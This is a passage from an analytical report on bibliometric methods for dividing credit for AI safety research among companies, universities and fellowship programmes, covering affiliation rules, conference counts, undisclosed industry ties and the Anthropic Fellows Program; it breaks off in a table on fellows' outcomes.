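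### Dividing papers between companies and universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used the same method to count papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords and then asking a language model to confirm each match. Their definition is much wider than the one Delaney and colleagues used, and includes bias, privacy, and the testing of models' performance.

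They report the numbers before and after fractional counting, so it's possible to see what the rule does.

| Papers | Universities | Companies | Companies' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability, before | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety and reliability, after | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| Other generative AI, before | 6,104 | 2,157 | 26% |
| Other generative AI, after | 3,140 | 1,272 | 29% |

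The percentages are calculated from the counts by Strauss and colleagues, who label the last two rows "All Generative AI". Despite the label, those rows must exclude the safety papers, because all four unadjusted counts are needed to reach the total of 9,439. Safety papers therefore make up 383 of the companies' 2,540 papers (15%), not 383 of 2,157 (18%), as the label implies.

Fractional counting raised the companies' share from 33% to 37%, even though it stops a single company author from earning a full paper. The companies' count of safety papers fell to 67% of its original total, while the universities' count fell to 55%. The likely reason is that university authors wrote more often with people outside the eleven institutions, such as colleagues at Oxford or at a non-profit, whose shares were credited to neither group. The rise in the companies' share therefore probably reflects which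 universities were on the list more than who did the work.

After the adjustment, the two columns hold 693 papers' worth of authorship out of 1,178, so the comparison may leave out as much as 41% of the authorship. The companies' share of all authorship on these papers could therefore be as low as 22%. It could also be higher, because the 1,178 may include some papers twice. The university and company figures add up to exactly 1,178, and Strauss and colleagues say that they kept distinct pairs of paper and institution, so a paper from both Stanford and Google may have been counted once for each. The true share lies between 22% and 37%.

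#### One affiliation per author

Strauss and colleagues assigned each author one institution. If an author listed several and one was among the eleven, the team used that one. Otherwise they used whichever came first in the data. This avoids counting anyone twice, but it favours the institutions the team chose to study. A professor at the University of Toronto who also lists Google DeepMind would count entirely for Google DeepMind, even if they worked there only one day a week, because Toronto isn't on the list. In the invented six-author paper, the lab would get 3/6. If the professor were at Stanford, both employers would be on the list, and the rule as the team describes it doesn't determine which one counts.

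OpenAlex, the open database of publications that supplied most of the data, contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues took them from the company's website. They also used OpenAI's website to fill gaps, and drew partly on the collection that Delaney and colleagues had made. Whether Anthropic gets credit for a paper therefore depends again on whether the paper is on its website. If Berkeley researchers write a paper with three Anthropic employees and Anthropic posts it, Anthropic can get its share. If Anthropic doesn't post it, the paper still enters the sample through OpenAlex because of its Berkeley authors, but the Anthropic employees' shares presumably go to nobody.

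The team counted Google and DeepMind together, and they account for 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI after the adjustment. OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic has 62. The results for companies as a group therefore largely reflect Google's papers.

The companies wrote 30% of the generative AI papers after adjustment but received 60% of the citations, averaging 78 per paper against 22 for the universities. Strauss and colleagues point out that citations don't measure originality, since universities may establish ideas that companies later apply. Citation totals also depend heavily on a few papers. The team noticed that the data seemed to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, compared with the companies' total of about 120,000 for all of generative AI.

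#### How much the two groups write together

Strauss and colleagues remark in a footnote that they found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and the universities, but they don't give a number. They add that academics constantly move to company labs and back, which joint papers wouldn't show.

The counting method would make co-authorship look rare even if it were common. Someone with posts at both Stanford and Google counts for only one of them, so a paper they wrote alone would never count as joint. A paper by Google DeepMind and Oxford doesn't count as joint either, because Oxford isn't on the list. OpenAlex data can't show any joint papers with Anthropic.

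There is some independent support for the remark. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to label each one as academic, industrial or mixed. In every major subfield, mixed papers were much rarer than they would have been if authors had mixed at random. Some shortfall is to be expected, though, because people in any field mostly write with colleagues in the same building. The study also covers all companies and all of AI, so it can't show how often a safety researcher at Berkeley writes with one at Anthropic.

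Maganur and Kejriwal also tested how well a program can read affiliations. On 100 records that they checked by hand, three language models got between 86% and 91% of the labels right, and the team added a step that used email addresses to settle unclear cases. In one of their examples, the program lists "Computer Science Engineering" as an academic institution alongside Arizona State University. That paper counts as mixed either way, because it also has an IBM author. But a count that divides credit for each paper among its institutions would give a share to the invented one, leaving less for the others.

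### Conference papers, searched to the acknowledgements

The count most relevant to joint work, compiled in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025). A language model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 of the papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The number of safety papers grew from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS had taken place.

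They then got the full text of roughly 2,300 of the safety papers and used a program to search the first page and acknowledgements of each for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgement rather than a passing mention, and picked the organisation that had led the paper. About 600 papers had a confirmed tie to at least one name on the list.

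By primary organisation, MATS has 48 papers, Mila (an academic AI institute in Montreal) has 46 and Google DeepMind has 42. By any affiliation, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Google DeepMind's staff therefore co-wrote about 65 papers that another organisation led, roughly three in five of the company's total. The compilers take the gap as a sign that lab researchers often co-author and mentor work that others lead. This seems at odds with the remark about surprisingly little co-authorship, but these counts include Anthropic's papers and outside co-authors from any organisation, including MATS.

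OpenAI and Anthropic each led at most 42 papers, because otherwise they would have ranked above Google DeepMind. Someone else therefore led at least 32 of OpenAI's 74 papers and at least 9 of Anthropic's 51.

#### A stricter test for companies

The ranking by primary organisation doesn't compare organisations fairly, because the compilers held companies to a stricter standard. A company could be the primary organisation only if its own authors led the paper, so one Google DeepMind researcher among university authors wasn't enough. The compilers deliberately used looser criteria for other organisations, so Mila became the primary organisation on some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. MATS and similar programmes could be credited with a paper even if their names appeared only in the acknowledgements.

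There's a good reason to treat a programme this way: MATS fellows often go back to a university and list only that, so a strict rule would give MATS almost nothing. But part of what a mentoring programme contributes is its mentors' time, and many of those mentors work at labs. When a Google DeepMind researcher supervises a MATS fellow, the paper is credited to MATS and the company can gain at most an affiliation. The compilers say that Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's numbers would rise significantly if they counted papers with those companies' staff as secondary authors.

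Google DeepMind would get even less credit for *Thought Anchors*, because the paper's two senior authors list no affiliation. The paper would not be counted for the lab, even in the any-affiliation count. If the program found the mention of MATS in the end notes, it would record MATS as the primary organisation.

#### Where Anthropic's fellows go

The compilers name the Anthropic Fellows Program, along with MATS, as a programme that counts as the hosting organisation. That can be read in two ways. If the programme is its own entry, *The Hot Mess of AI* would go to "Anthropic Fellows", and Anthropic's total of led papers would exclude the fellows' work. If the host is Anthropic, a fellow's acknowledgement could be enough to make Anthropic the primary organisation, although in every other case a company's authors have to lead the paper.

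The same uncertainty affects the 51 papers with an Anthropic affiliation, because some may list only the fellowship and have no Anthropic employee among the authors. The compilers have published their spreadsheets and the instructions they gave the language model, so anyone can check this paper by paper. Until someone does, it's safest to treat 51 as the number of papers that print the name Anthropic in some form.

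#### What the search missed

The compilers call their results a lower bound and estimate that they missed around 10% of organisations' affiliations. They searched for a fixed list of names, so no other organisation can appear. They searched only page one and the start of the acknowledgements, so they could miss a mentor thanked late in an appendix. If the misses were spread evenly, correcting for them would raise each of the three labs' totals by about a ninth. But the compilers probably missed mentors more often than authors, because authors' institutions are nearly always on the first page.

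Acknowledgements did reveal a lot of philanthropic funding. Authors credit Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, in 120 papers. The next most credited philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, in 8. A paper can have any of these ties without a lab being involved, so the 600 papers with a tracked tie are connected to the organised safety community, but only some are connected to a lab.

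#### A falling share

The share of safety papers with a tracked tie has fallen. About a third of the papers from before 2026 had one (roughly 450 of 1,350), compared with 16% in 2026 (150 of 954). In 2019 the share was 5 of 9, too few papers to say much about that year.

The compilers conclude that the dedicated safety organisations publish more each year but that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside them. That is plausible, and it would mean that labs and their partners have a shrinking share of conference safety work. But the measured share could also fall for two other reasons. The list of organisations may miss newer ones. Mainstream researchers may also increasingly describe ordinary work in the language of safety, so a language model that reads only titles and abstracts would class more of it as safety, enlarging the total even if nobody had entered or left the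 field. Neither would mean that the labs had become less important to the papers they were already helping with.

### Bounds on the labs' share

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many conference safety papers have a lab author. The three labs' any-affiliation counts add up to 107 + 74 + 51 = 232. Some papers may have authors from two labs, and the sum counts those twice. So if $D$ is the number of separate papers with at least one author from the three labs,

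$$107 \le D \le 232.$$

$D$ would be at its lower limit only if every OpenAI and Anthropic paper also had a Google DeepMind author. Rival labs probably don't write together often, so $D$ is likely to be close to 232. A count of 232 would be 10% of the roughly 2,300 papers and 39% of the 600 papers with a tracked tie. The lower limit is about 5% of all the papers and 18% of those with a tracked tie.

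Both 10% and 39% are correct, but they are percentages of different sets of papers. The 10% figure is the share of safety research at these conferences that has a lab author. The 39% figure is closer to what people in the organised safety community see, because they mostly read one another's papers and could easily conclude that labs contribute to nearly half of all safety research. Quoting either figure without saying what it is a percentage of can make the labs look marginal or dominant, even though the rule for assigning papers is the same.

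Each of the three labs led at most 42 papers, so together they led at most 126, or 5.5% of the 2,300. The any-affiliation rule gives a share about twice as high as the primary-organisation rule does. Switching between the two denominators changes the result by nearly a factor of four.

Correcting for the estimated 10% of missed affiliations would raise the count from 232 to about 258, or 11% of the papers. This count covers only printed affiliations, so the number of papers with a lab tie could be higher.

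The labs' share shrinks much further under wider definitions of safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research around the world, uses a machine-learning model to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. In ETO's *AI safety* tables for 2019 to 2024, 11,829 articles have authors at American institutions. ETO gives this as 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. Carnegie Mellon University has the most, with 646. Google has 363, or about 0.6% of the total, and Microsoft has 326. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the top ten companies, where Baidu is tenth with 76.

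| What counts as the whole | Size | Lab or company part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's safety articles, 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | Google: 363 | 0.6% |
| Conference safety papers, 2019–2026 | about 2,300 | three labs: up to 232 | up to 10% |
| Conference papers with a tracked tie | about 600 | three labs: up to 232 | up to 39% |
| Strauss and colleagues, all authorship | up to 1,178 | five companies: 255 | 22% or more |
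| Strauss and colleagues, tracked authorship only | 693 | five companies: 255 | 37% |

The rows cover different years and companies and use different rules, so they can't be averaged. Google's share falls from 4.7% of the conference papers (107 of 2,300) to 0.6% of ETO's articles, even though both counts use an any-affiliation rule. A researcher at a frontier lab would place most of ETO's articles in some other field. ETO says that its definition is very broad and that its model sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

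Broad automated counts are also unstable. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier report covering 2018 to 2023, counted about 45,000 articles, with Google among the three largest producers. It found that 30% had American authors, which implies about 13,500 American articles. The later tables cover 2019 to 2024, replacing a year when the field was much smaller, but they show fewer American articles and rank Google seventh. Research output can't have changed that way, so ETO must have changed its data or its model between the two editions, or lost some affiliations. ETO warns that some articles lack information about where their authors work, and an any-affiliation count misses authors with no recorded institution.

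### What conference papers leave out

Labs have less reason than universities to submit their work to conferences. A PhD student needs accepted papers to graduate and find a job, but a lab can put a report on its own website and expect people to read it. Conference data omit those reports, such as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, along with workshop papers, preprints, blog posts and rejected papers. So the conference count probably understates the work that labs do by themselves, while the website counts by Delaney and Finke consist almost entirely of such work.

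It's hard to tell how leaving out preprints affects the share of joint work. Fellows on short programmes often publish preprints and blog posts, some of which never reach a conference. Other fellows write conference papers because they want academic jobs. Adding preprints might raise the number of papers with lab ties, but it would also add thousands of preprints from universities with no connection to labs.

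The compilers found only 9 conference papers on AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to) and 5 on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave so that they can study the problem), compared with 657 on interpretability. A language model gave each paper a single subject, so some work on control is probably filed under monitoring or safeguards. Even so, if labs and their fellows are especially active in control and model organisms, conference papers are a poor measure of their part in that work.

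*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, added roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept those that a language model was confident were about safety. The collection now holds close to 4,000 papers. Because it grew through citations, it leans toward the topics of the first 350. It also contains few blog posts. A former member of Anthropic's interpretability team suggested adding the papers on that team's own site. The collection's compiler replied that it already had most of them, because they also exist as preprints, but was missing two. The compiler also says the method under-represents work without a preprint, so it is likely to miss reports that a lab publishes only on its own site.

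## Studies that check authors' ties against other records

Researchers need records outside the papers to find help that authors didn't disclose. They usually take a set of papers, look up the authors' past jobs, grants and collaborators, and compare the results with what the papers disclose. They can use CVs, personal web pages or companies' lists of grant winners. They can also use publication databases, because an author's older papers may list a job at a company or funding from one.

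Checking authors' ties against other records can reveal a professor's unlisted lab post, an old internship, or a grant that ended before the paper appeared. It also gives a rough idea of how often authors omit such ties, which the papers alone can't show.

The search finds a tie between a company and a person, though, and the company may have had nothing to do with the paper. If Google paid for an author's work on maps three years ago, that money did not fund the author's new paper on deception in language models. The old grant doesn't matter for deciding who made the paper possible, but it may matter for judging whether the author is independent of Google, since the author may be hoping for another grant.

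### Industry ties in social media research

The closest example comes from research on social media, where, as in AI safety, scientists often need a company's help to study its product. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 articles by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each author, they recorded every year in which Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed them, funded them, or had staff who co-wrote with them. They used OpenAlex, the database that Strauss and colleagues used, and companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They then confirmed every job and grant by hand from a source other than OpenAlex.

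The team applied the any-tie rule to people's histories, counting a paper as tied if at least one author had such a link within the journal's period for declaring competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. The share of tied papers depended heavily on which sources the team searched.

| Where the tie appears | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| An author lists a company as employer | 8% |
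| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| Anywhere in the paper, including the acknowledgements | 20% |
| Public records of the authors' jobs, grants and collaborations | 49% |

A program that read only the affiliations would have found about a sixth of the papers with ties, and reading every paper in full would have found about four in ten. Authors declared no competing interests in 227 of the papers, but 42% of those papers had a tie.

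Some of these omissions are probably innocent. Past collaboration was the most common kind of tie, ahead of funding, and employment was rare. Many scientists wouldn't think to declare that they once wrote a paper with someone at Microsoft, and it is debatable whether they should. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar mix of collaboration, funding and employment in papers that disclosed a tie and papers that didn't. If authors were leaving out only collaborations, the undisclosed ties would have included far fewer grants.

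Only 21% of the authors had a tie, but 49% of the papers did, because a paper counts as tied if any one of its authors is. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of support, which the team calculated by adding up the years each author had received support from each company. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie.

The 49% is probably too low, because public records don't show unrestricted gifts, share ownership, consulting or unpublished collaborations. To test how much those records missed, Bak-Coleman and colleagues also read the CVs they could find for academics who had edited the papers. Published funding statements and companies' award lists showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The researchers point out that the missing years may not change the count of tied papers much, because they may belong to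 people whom the search had already marked as tied. Still, a search for lab grants that uses only public sources would probably miss most of them.

About a third of the 80 academic editors had a tie of their own, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals published. None of the published papers disclosed an editor's tie. The team estimated that about 80% of the papers had a tied author, editor or reviewer, assuming that anonymous reviewers had ties as often as named ones. That estimate is less certain than the other figures, since reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't. Editors and reviewers can stop a paper from being published, though their ties have no bearing on who deserves credit for the work.

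The team has not released its data because it could not anonymize the people in it, so outsiders can't recheck the matching.

### Company money behind AI papers

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used acknowledgements to identify company funding of AI papers. They studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, apparently all from 2018 to 2022, and took the funders' names from Scopus, a large commercial database of publications that extracts them from each paper. They picked out the companies by reading through the 4,206 names that appeared at least ten times in their wider collection, then had a program look for those companies among the rarer names. Any funder that was neither public nor non-profit counted as industry, which is a wider category than the "Big Tech" in the title.

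About 10% of the papers acknowledged company money, 51% acknowledged only other funders, and 40% acknowledged no funder. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas treat these figures as a lower bound because authors sometimes forget to name a funder. They had no other records to check the acknowledgements against, so a group that used a company's computing credits and didn't mention them would be among the 40%.

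In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) used authors' CVs to check their ties. They picked one author at random from each paper at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five of the researchers then searched for each chosen author's CV and web page. After some of the chosen authors withdrew or couldn't be reached, 681 remained.

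Of these authors, 30% had a company affiliation at the time. Among the faculty with information online, 66% had received a grant or award from a company (72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe). Among the students, 74% had won a company scholarship or interned at a company. By comparison, Gnewuch and Ruas found that 11% of papers in natural language processing acknowledged company funding.

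The two figures measure different things, so the large gap between them should be read with care. Abdalla and colleagues counted ties over a whole career, so a professor who won one small company award years ago counts the same as one whose entire group is funded by a company. They did not compare the CVs with what each person's paper disclosed, and most of these ties probably had no bearing on the paper that put the person in the sample.

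They tested how reliable such a search is by having another annotator repeat it for 20 authors. The two annotators agreed in 85% of cases on whether the person had received company grants, but in only 54% on which companies had given them. In most disagreements, one annotator had found something and the other had found nothing. The test was small, but the 54% is the relevant figure for assigning credit to a particular lab.

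Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) used an earlier version of this approach in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They checked 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of these companies. Because the funding of the other 118 is unknown, the true share of all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. Counting past jobs and student funding as well raises the number with ties to 84% of the 149, or 47% of all 267.

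Abdalla and Abdalla worried most about research on the ethics of AI. Of the 33 professors in that field with known funding, 19 (58%) had received company money, the same share as among professors who worked on AI of any kind (48 of 83). Their data therefore don't suggest that companies favored ethics researchers over other AI researchers. They also looked at 17 commentaries on AI's effects on society in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that 10 had an author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies. They didn't record which of the 10 disclosed the link, so this finding doesn't measure disclosure.

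### Whether tied papers differ from the rest

Company ties matter more if they go with different kinds of research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers they studied into five groups by shared references. Ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, social networks and political behaviour, more common in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

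We would expect this pattern if companies preferred research on users to research on their products. Company money or contact could have led scientists to change what they studied, or companies could have backed scientists who already studied users. Critics of the platforms may also not have applied. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data can't show whether companies changed what scientists studied or chose scientists who already studied users. They also didn't test whether tied papers on the same topic came to different conclusions.

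Companies can change a field by choosing which scientists to support, even if no scientist changes their mind. The sample had nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, and company support may be part of the reason. Whether support selects scientists or changes their minds can affect how credit should be divided, because a lab's counterfactual contribution is small if the scientist would have done the same study without its money.

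The AI studies show clearer differences in attention than in content. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for papers with none. They also reported that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups, but this comparison is unreliable. The percentages match each group's h5-index (the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. A group's h5-index usually grows more slowly than the group does, so this calculation favours the smallest group, here the company-funded papers.

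The differences in what the papers cite are small. Company-funded papers made 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funders and 72% for unfunded papers. The works they cited were 4.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas call company-funded research insular, but on their own measure the other two groups favoured papers from their own group more strongly. They also say that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. That seems to be a mistake, since they report a correlation of 0.133, which would account for less than 2%.

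*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes an earlier comparison of 10,000 machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2019. University papers took up fashionable technical topics about two years later than company papers, but the two groups used terms about social impact at similar rates. The comparison grouped papers by printed affiliation, so any university paper with an undisclosed company tie is in the wrong group, which would tend to make real differences look smaller.

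The best evidence that industry funding is associated with different results comes from outside computing. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites a review in which nutrition studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry funding. That figure can't be assumed to apply to AI safety papers, because they rarely have one obvious product whose sales depend on the result. The nearest equivalent would be a study of whether a lab's own safeguards work.

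Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers' topics before and after they join a company. If the topics change only afterwards, influence becomes the more likely explanation. Some people join because their interests have already started to shift, so the comparison would need to cover the few years before the move.

### Authors with two employers

Authors across science increasingly list more than one institution on their papers. Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2019), in *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, examined 22 million journal articles from 1996 to 2019 by authors in 40 countries. The share of authors who listed more than one institution rose from about 10% to 16%. By 2019, nearly a third of all articles and about a quarter of those in computer science had at least one such author.

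Most authors with several affiliations listed two academic institutions, or a university and a hospital. Few listed a company, even in computer science and engineering. Bosten and Kleinberg cite the same study as finding that under 3% to 4.6% of authors with several affiliations, depending on the field, listed both a university and a company. If 16% of authors have several affiliations, fewer than 1% of all authors would list that combination.

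This is probably too low for AI. Hottenrott and colleagues used only journals, while AI researchers often prefer conferences and preprints. They could count only the affiliations that authors listed on their papers. Scopus, their data source, also did not record the type of a substantial share of the second institutions, some of which may have been small companies.

Institutions also have reasons to collect affiliations. Hottenrott and colleagues give the example of a research institute with two staff that would overtake a college with three, without any additional research, if two people at a nearby university also listed the institute. They found that after the French and Norwegian governments began giving extra money to selected universities, authors in those countries became 11 percentage points more likely to list several institutions, relative to authors in comparison countries. Under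 whole counting, a lab that gave part-time titles to professors would gain papers in the same way, whether or not it intended to.

#### How databases sort employers

An author's two affiliations affect a count only if the database records what type of institution each one is. Färber and Tampakis linked each institution to a public register that labels it as education, company, non-profit, government or another type, and then compared only education with company. A fellow who listed a non-profit scheme such as MATS would belong to neither group. A lab's label can also be arguable, because the register defines a company as a private business that aims to make a profit, and OpenAI began as a non-profit.

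Other researchers make their own list of companies, and the choice of list can affect the result more than the affiliations printed on the papers. Abdalla and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the archive of natural language processing papers, for papers whose authors listed one of the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange, and got 14% for 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg searched the same archive for brand names and for abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH", and got 36% for the same year. They used a somewhat different set of conferences and workshops, and their wider search may have produced some false matches. But much of the difference must come from companies missing from the first list, including OpenAI.

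Bosten and Kleinberg also report that only 1,574 of the 16,226 papers with a company author came entirely from company authors, so about nine in ten had an author from outside a company as well. Like the conference counts, this fits badly with Strauss and colleagues' remark that companies and universities write little together. Some of this joint work may come from interns who listed their university as their affiliation while working at the company.

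#### Professors who spend part of their time at a company

Some professors take leave to work at a company or hold a joint appointment with one. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) describes the drawbacks. A professor who is at the university for half or a fifth of the time can give less to students, recruiting and running the department. The company may expect the professor to steer research toward its products and deadlines, possibly including the research of students who have no contract with it. The professor may also find it harder to judge a rival company's work fairly. When the professor publishes or gives a talk, the audience may not know which employer, if either, the professor is representing.

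The case for such posts is mostly about access. Hottenrott and colleagues note that researchers take second affiliations to reach equipment and networks that their main employer can't offer. Bosten and Kleinberg list large private datasets and a greater effect on society among the legitimate reasons for working with companies. Even Abdalla and Abdalla, severe critics of company money, concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open up their secret systems. They would prefer a law requiring companies to give access to academics with no ties to them.

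Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers could get the same access without taking a second job at a lab. They can if a safety study needs only a public model, so a lab post then needs another justification, such as working daily with people who know how the model was trained. If the study needs an unreleased model, a lab post may be the easiest way to get access. Either way, the concern about students remains, because a student can't choose the terms of a supervisor's second job.

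Professors' work at labs complicates credit in two ways. A professor on full leave at a lab is temporarily a lab employee, even if the paper lists only the university. And if a professor spends four days a week at a lab and steers a student toward the lab's questions, the student's own paper may list only a university even though the lab had considerable influence on the choice of topic. Finding this influence would require checking the supervisor's history, not the student's, and knowing how the supervisor divided the week.

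### When an author changes jobs before the paper appears

AI researchers often leave universities for companies. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) uses publication records to measure these moves. Färber and Tampakis summarise its finding that deep learning researchers, and those whose work had more impact, were more likely to leave. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an estimate that a quarter of the AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry.

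A doctoral student might run a safety experiment in the spring, join a lab in September and post the paper in November, listing the university, the lab or both as her affiliation. If she lists only the lab, first-author counting gives the lab credit for the whole paper, even though she was an outside researcher when she did the work. If a lab researcher runs the experiment, leaves for a non-profit and lists only the non-profit, the lab gets no credit for work it paid for. Because researchers move mostly to companies, labs would on balance get too much credit if authors usually listed their newest employer. Listing the employer at the time of the work would cause no error, provided that readers knew this was the practice.

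Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched several years of older records, so their method would find the former lab researcher's old job. It would not help with the student, whose paper already shows a tie, because it is designed to find missing ties. It does not distinguish a tie that began after the work was finished from any other. To identify such a tie, a checker would need to know when the project started and when the author changed jobs, but publication records usually date a move only by the first paper with the new address.

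An author may discuss a job with a lab during a study and then decline the offer. No public record shows this, although she had a reason to please the lab for some months. A note on the first page saying where the authors did the work, and when any of them moved, would settle most of the simpler cases.

### What a check of AI safety papers would take

None of these studies focuses on AI safety papers. The closest samples are Abdalla and Abdalla's group of only 49 professors with papers on AI ethics, and Abdalla and colleagues' conference authors, whose papers are mostly on other topics.

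A study could reasonably start with the conference papers that a language model classed as safety research, and add some preprints to cover fellows and institutes that don't submit to conferences. A random sample of 300 would be enough. If half of the sampled papers had a lab tie, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, the same as in the social media study. Looking up one author per paper takes less work but can't show what share of papers have a tie, because a different author may have it. At five authors each, 300 papers would mean looking up as many as 1,500 people, roughly twice the number whose CVs Abdalla and colleagues read.

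The checker would need to record ties to the paper separately from ties to the person. A stipend that a lab paid an author during the study is a tie to the paper, while an internship two years earlier on another subject is a tie to the person. A combined count would be high and of little use to anyone who wants to know what labs contributed. This matters especially in safety research, where people move among a small number of programmes and institutes. If once co-writing a paper with a lab employee counts as a tie, a large share of the organised safety community may have one, and the count would hardly distinguish one paper from another.

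It would also help to ask the authors. Abdalla and colleagues had to email everyone in their sample to comply with European privacy law, and only six people replied with a CV, so a general request probably won't yield much. It might work better to ask two short questions, whether a lab paid for or supplied anything for this paper and who employed each author when the work began, though authors with something awkward to report might be the least likely to answer. Reading full CVs for part of the sample, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for editors, would show how much the other sources had missed.

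A missing disclosure also means little where nobody asked for one. The journals in the social media study require authors to declare competing interests. The ACL did not require a statement when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, and they recommend adding a checkbox at submission. A checker would therefore have to find out what each conference required in each year before calling a tie undisclosed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would like independent authors to state that they have had no funding, collaboration or employment with any company concerned. Such a statement about the labs in a safety paper would at least let readers distinguish authors who report no ties from those who don't address the question.

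The size of the gap in social media research is not a useful guide to the gap in AI safety research. In social media research, 49% of papers had a tie and 8% had a company employee among the authors, a ratio of about six. Up to 10% of conference safety papers have an author from one of the three labs, so the same ratio would put the share with a tie at up to 60%. But most of the 49% comes from past collaborations and grants, often on other projects, with companies that have funded academics for many years. Anthropic is much younger than Google or Microsoft and has had less time to build such relationships. Fellows also have some reason to name a lab in their papers, because a place on a competitive programme looks good, whereas a scientist studying the harms of Facebook gains little by mentioning Meta's money.

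Two of the findings probably carry over, because they depend less on the subject. Public records are likely to miss most individual grants, whoever gives them. A few senior people who appear on many papers are also likely to have most of the ties, so a checker with little time would learn most by starting with the last authors.

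## Records of fellowships and mentorship schemes

Organisations that run lab fellowships and mentorship schemes publish their terms to attract applicants. These terms often make clear who paid a paper's first author and who thought of the project, when the paper itself does not. They rarely cover which affiliation a fellow should list, so similar work can appear under a university, a scheme or a lab.

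### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic began its programme as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and planned for the first to start in March 2025. It offered each fellow six months with a stipend of $2,100 a week and about $10,000 a month for computing and other research costs. By the time it recruited for the groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic had cut the length to four months and raised the stipend to $3,850 a week and the computing budget to about $15,000 a month. Total pay per fellow therefore rose from about $55,000 to $67,000, while the total computing budget stayed at about $60,000.

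Anthropic matches fellows with mentors from its staff, who lead the projects and met their fellows weekly during the pilot. Anthropic describes the subjects as some of its "highest priority AI safety research questions". At the launch, it wrote that earlier work with outsiders had shown it could make faster progress on its own safety priorities by supporting newcomers. Its staff had finished about a dozen such projects in the previous year.

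Anthropic also said at the launch that all fellows' projects would use public services and open models. In the call for 2026 it said only that fellows would "primarily" do so. The looser wording allows work like Chen's, which included an experiment on an unfinished version of Claude, so an analyst can no longer assume that a fellow's paper used only public models.

Anthropic's pilot fellowship aimed for every fellow to be first author, or joint first author, of a safety paper. Anthropic now asks fellows for a public output, such as a paper. When a programme aims to make fellows first authors, a count of their first-author papers is weak evidence of who had the ideas.

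In its calls for applications, Anthropic doesn't tell fellows which affiliation to print, which may be why Hägele and Chen listed theirs differently.

The phrase "Anthropic fellow" is also becoming ambiguous. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that Anthropic will take on scientists, philosophers, economists and lawyers for four months from January 2027. They will have fixed-term contracts, mostly at its San Francisco headquarters, and earn $100,000 to $167,000 for the period. They will write datasets and tests that help Claude reason better in their fields, and Anthropic says that the work of more than 20 earlier STEM fellows already informs Claude's training. These fellows are much closer to temporary staff than to outside researchers, but a program that searches papers for "Anthropic fellow" would put them in the same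 group as Hägele.

### Why 80% became 65%

Anthropic has published two sets of figures on what became of its fellows.

| | Call for the May and July 2026 groups | Call for the January 2027 group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fellows | Not given | More than 200 since early 2025 |
| Research | Over 80% produced papers | Over 65% have published work |
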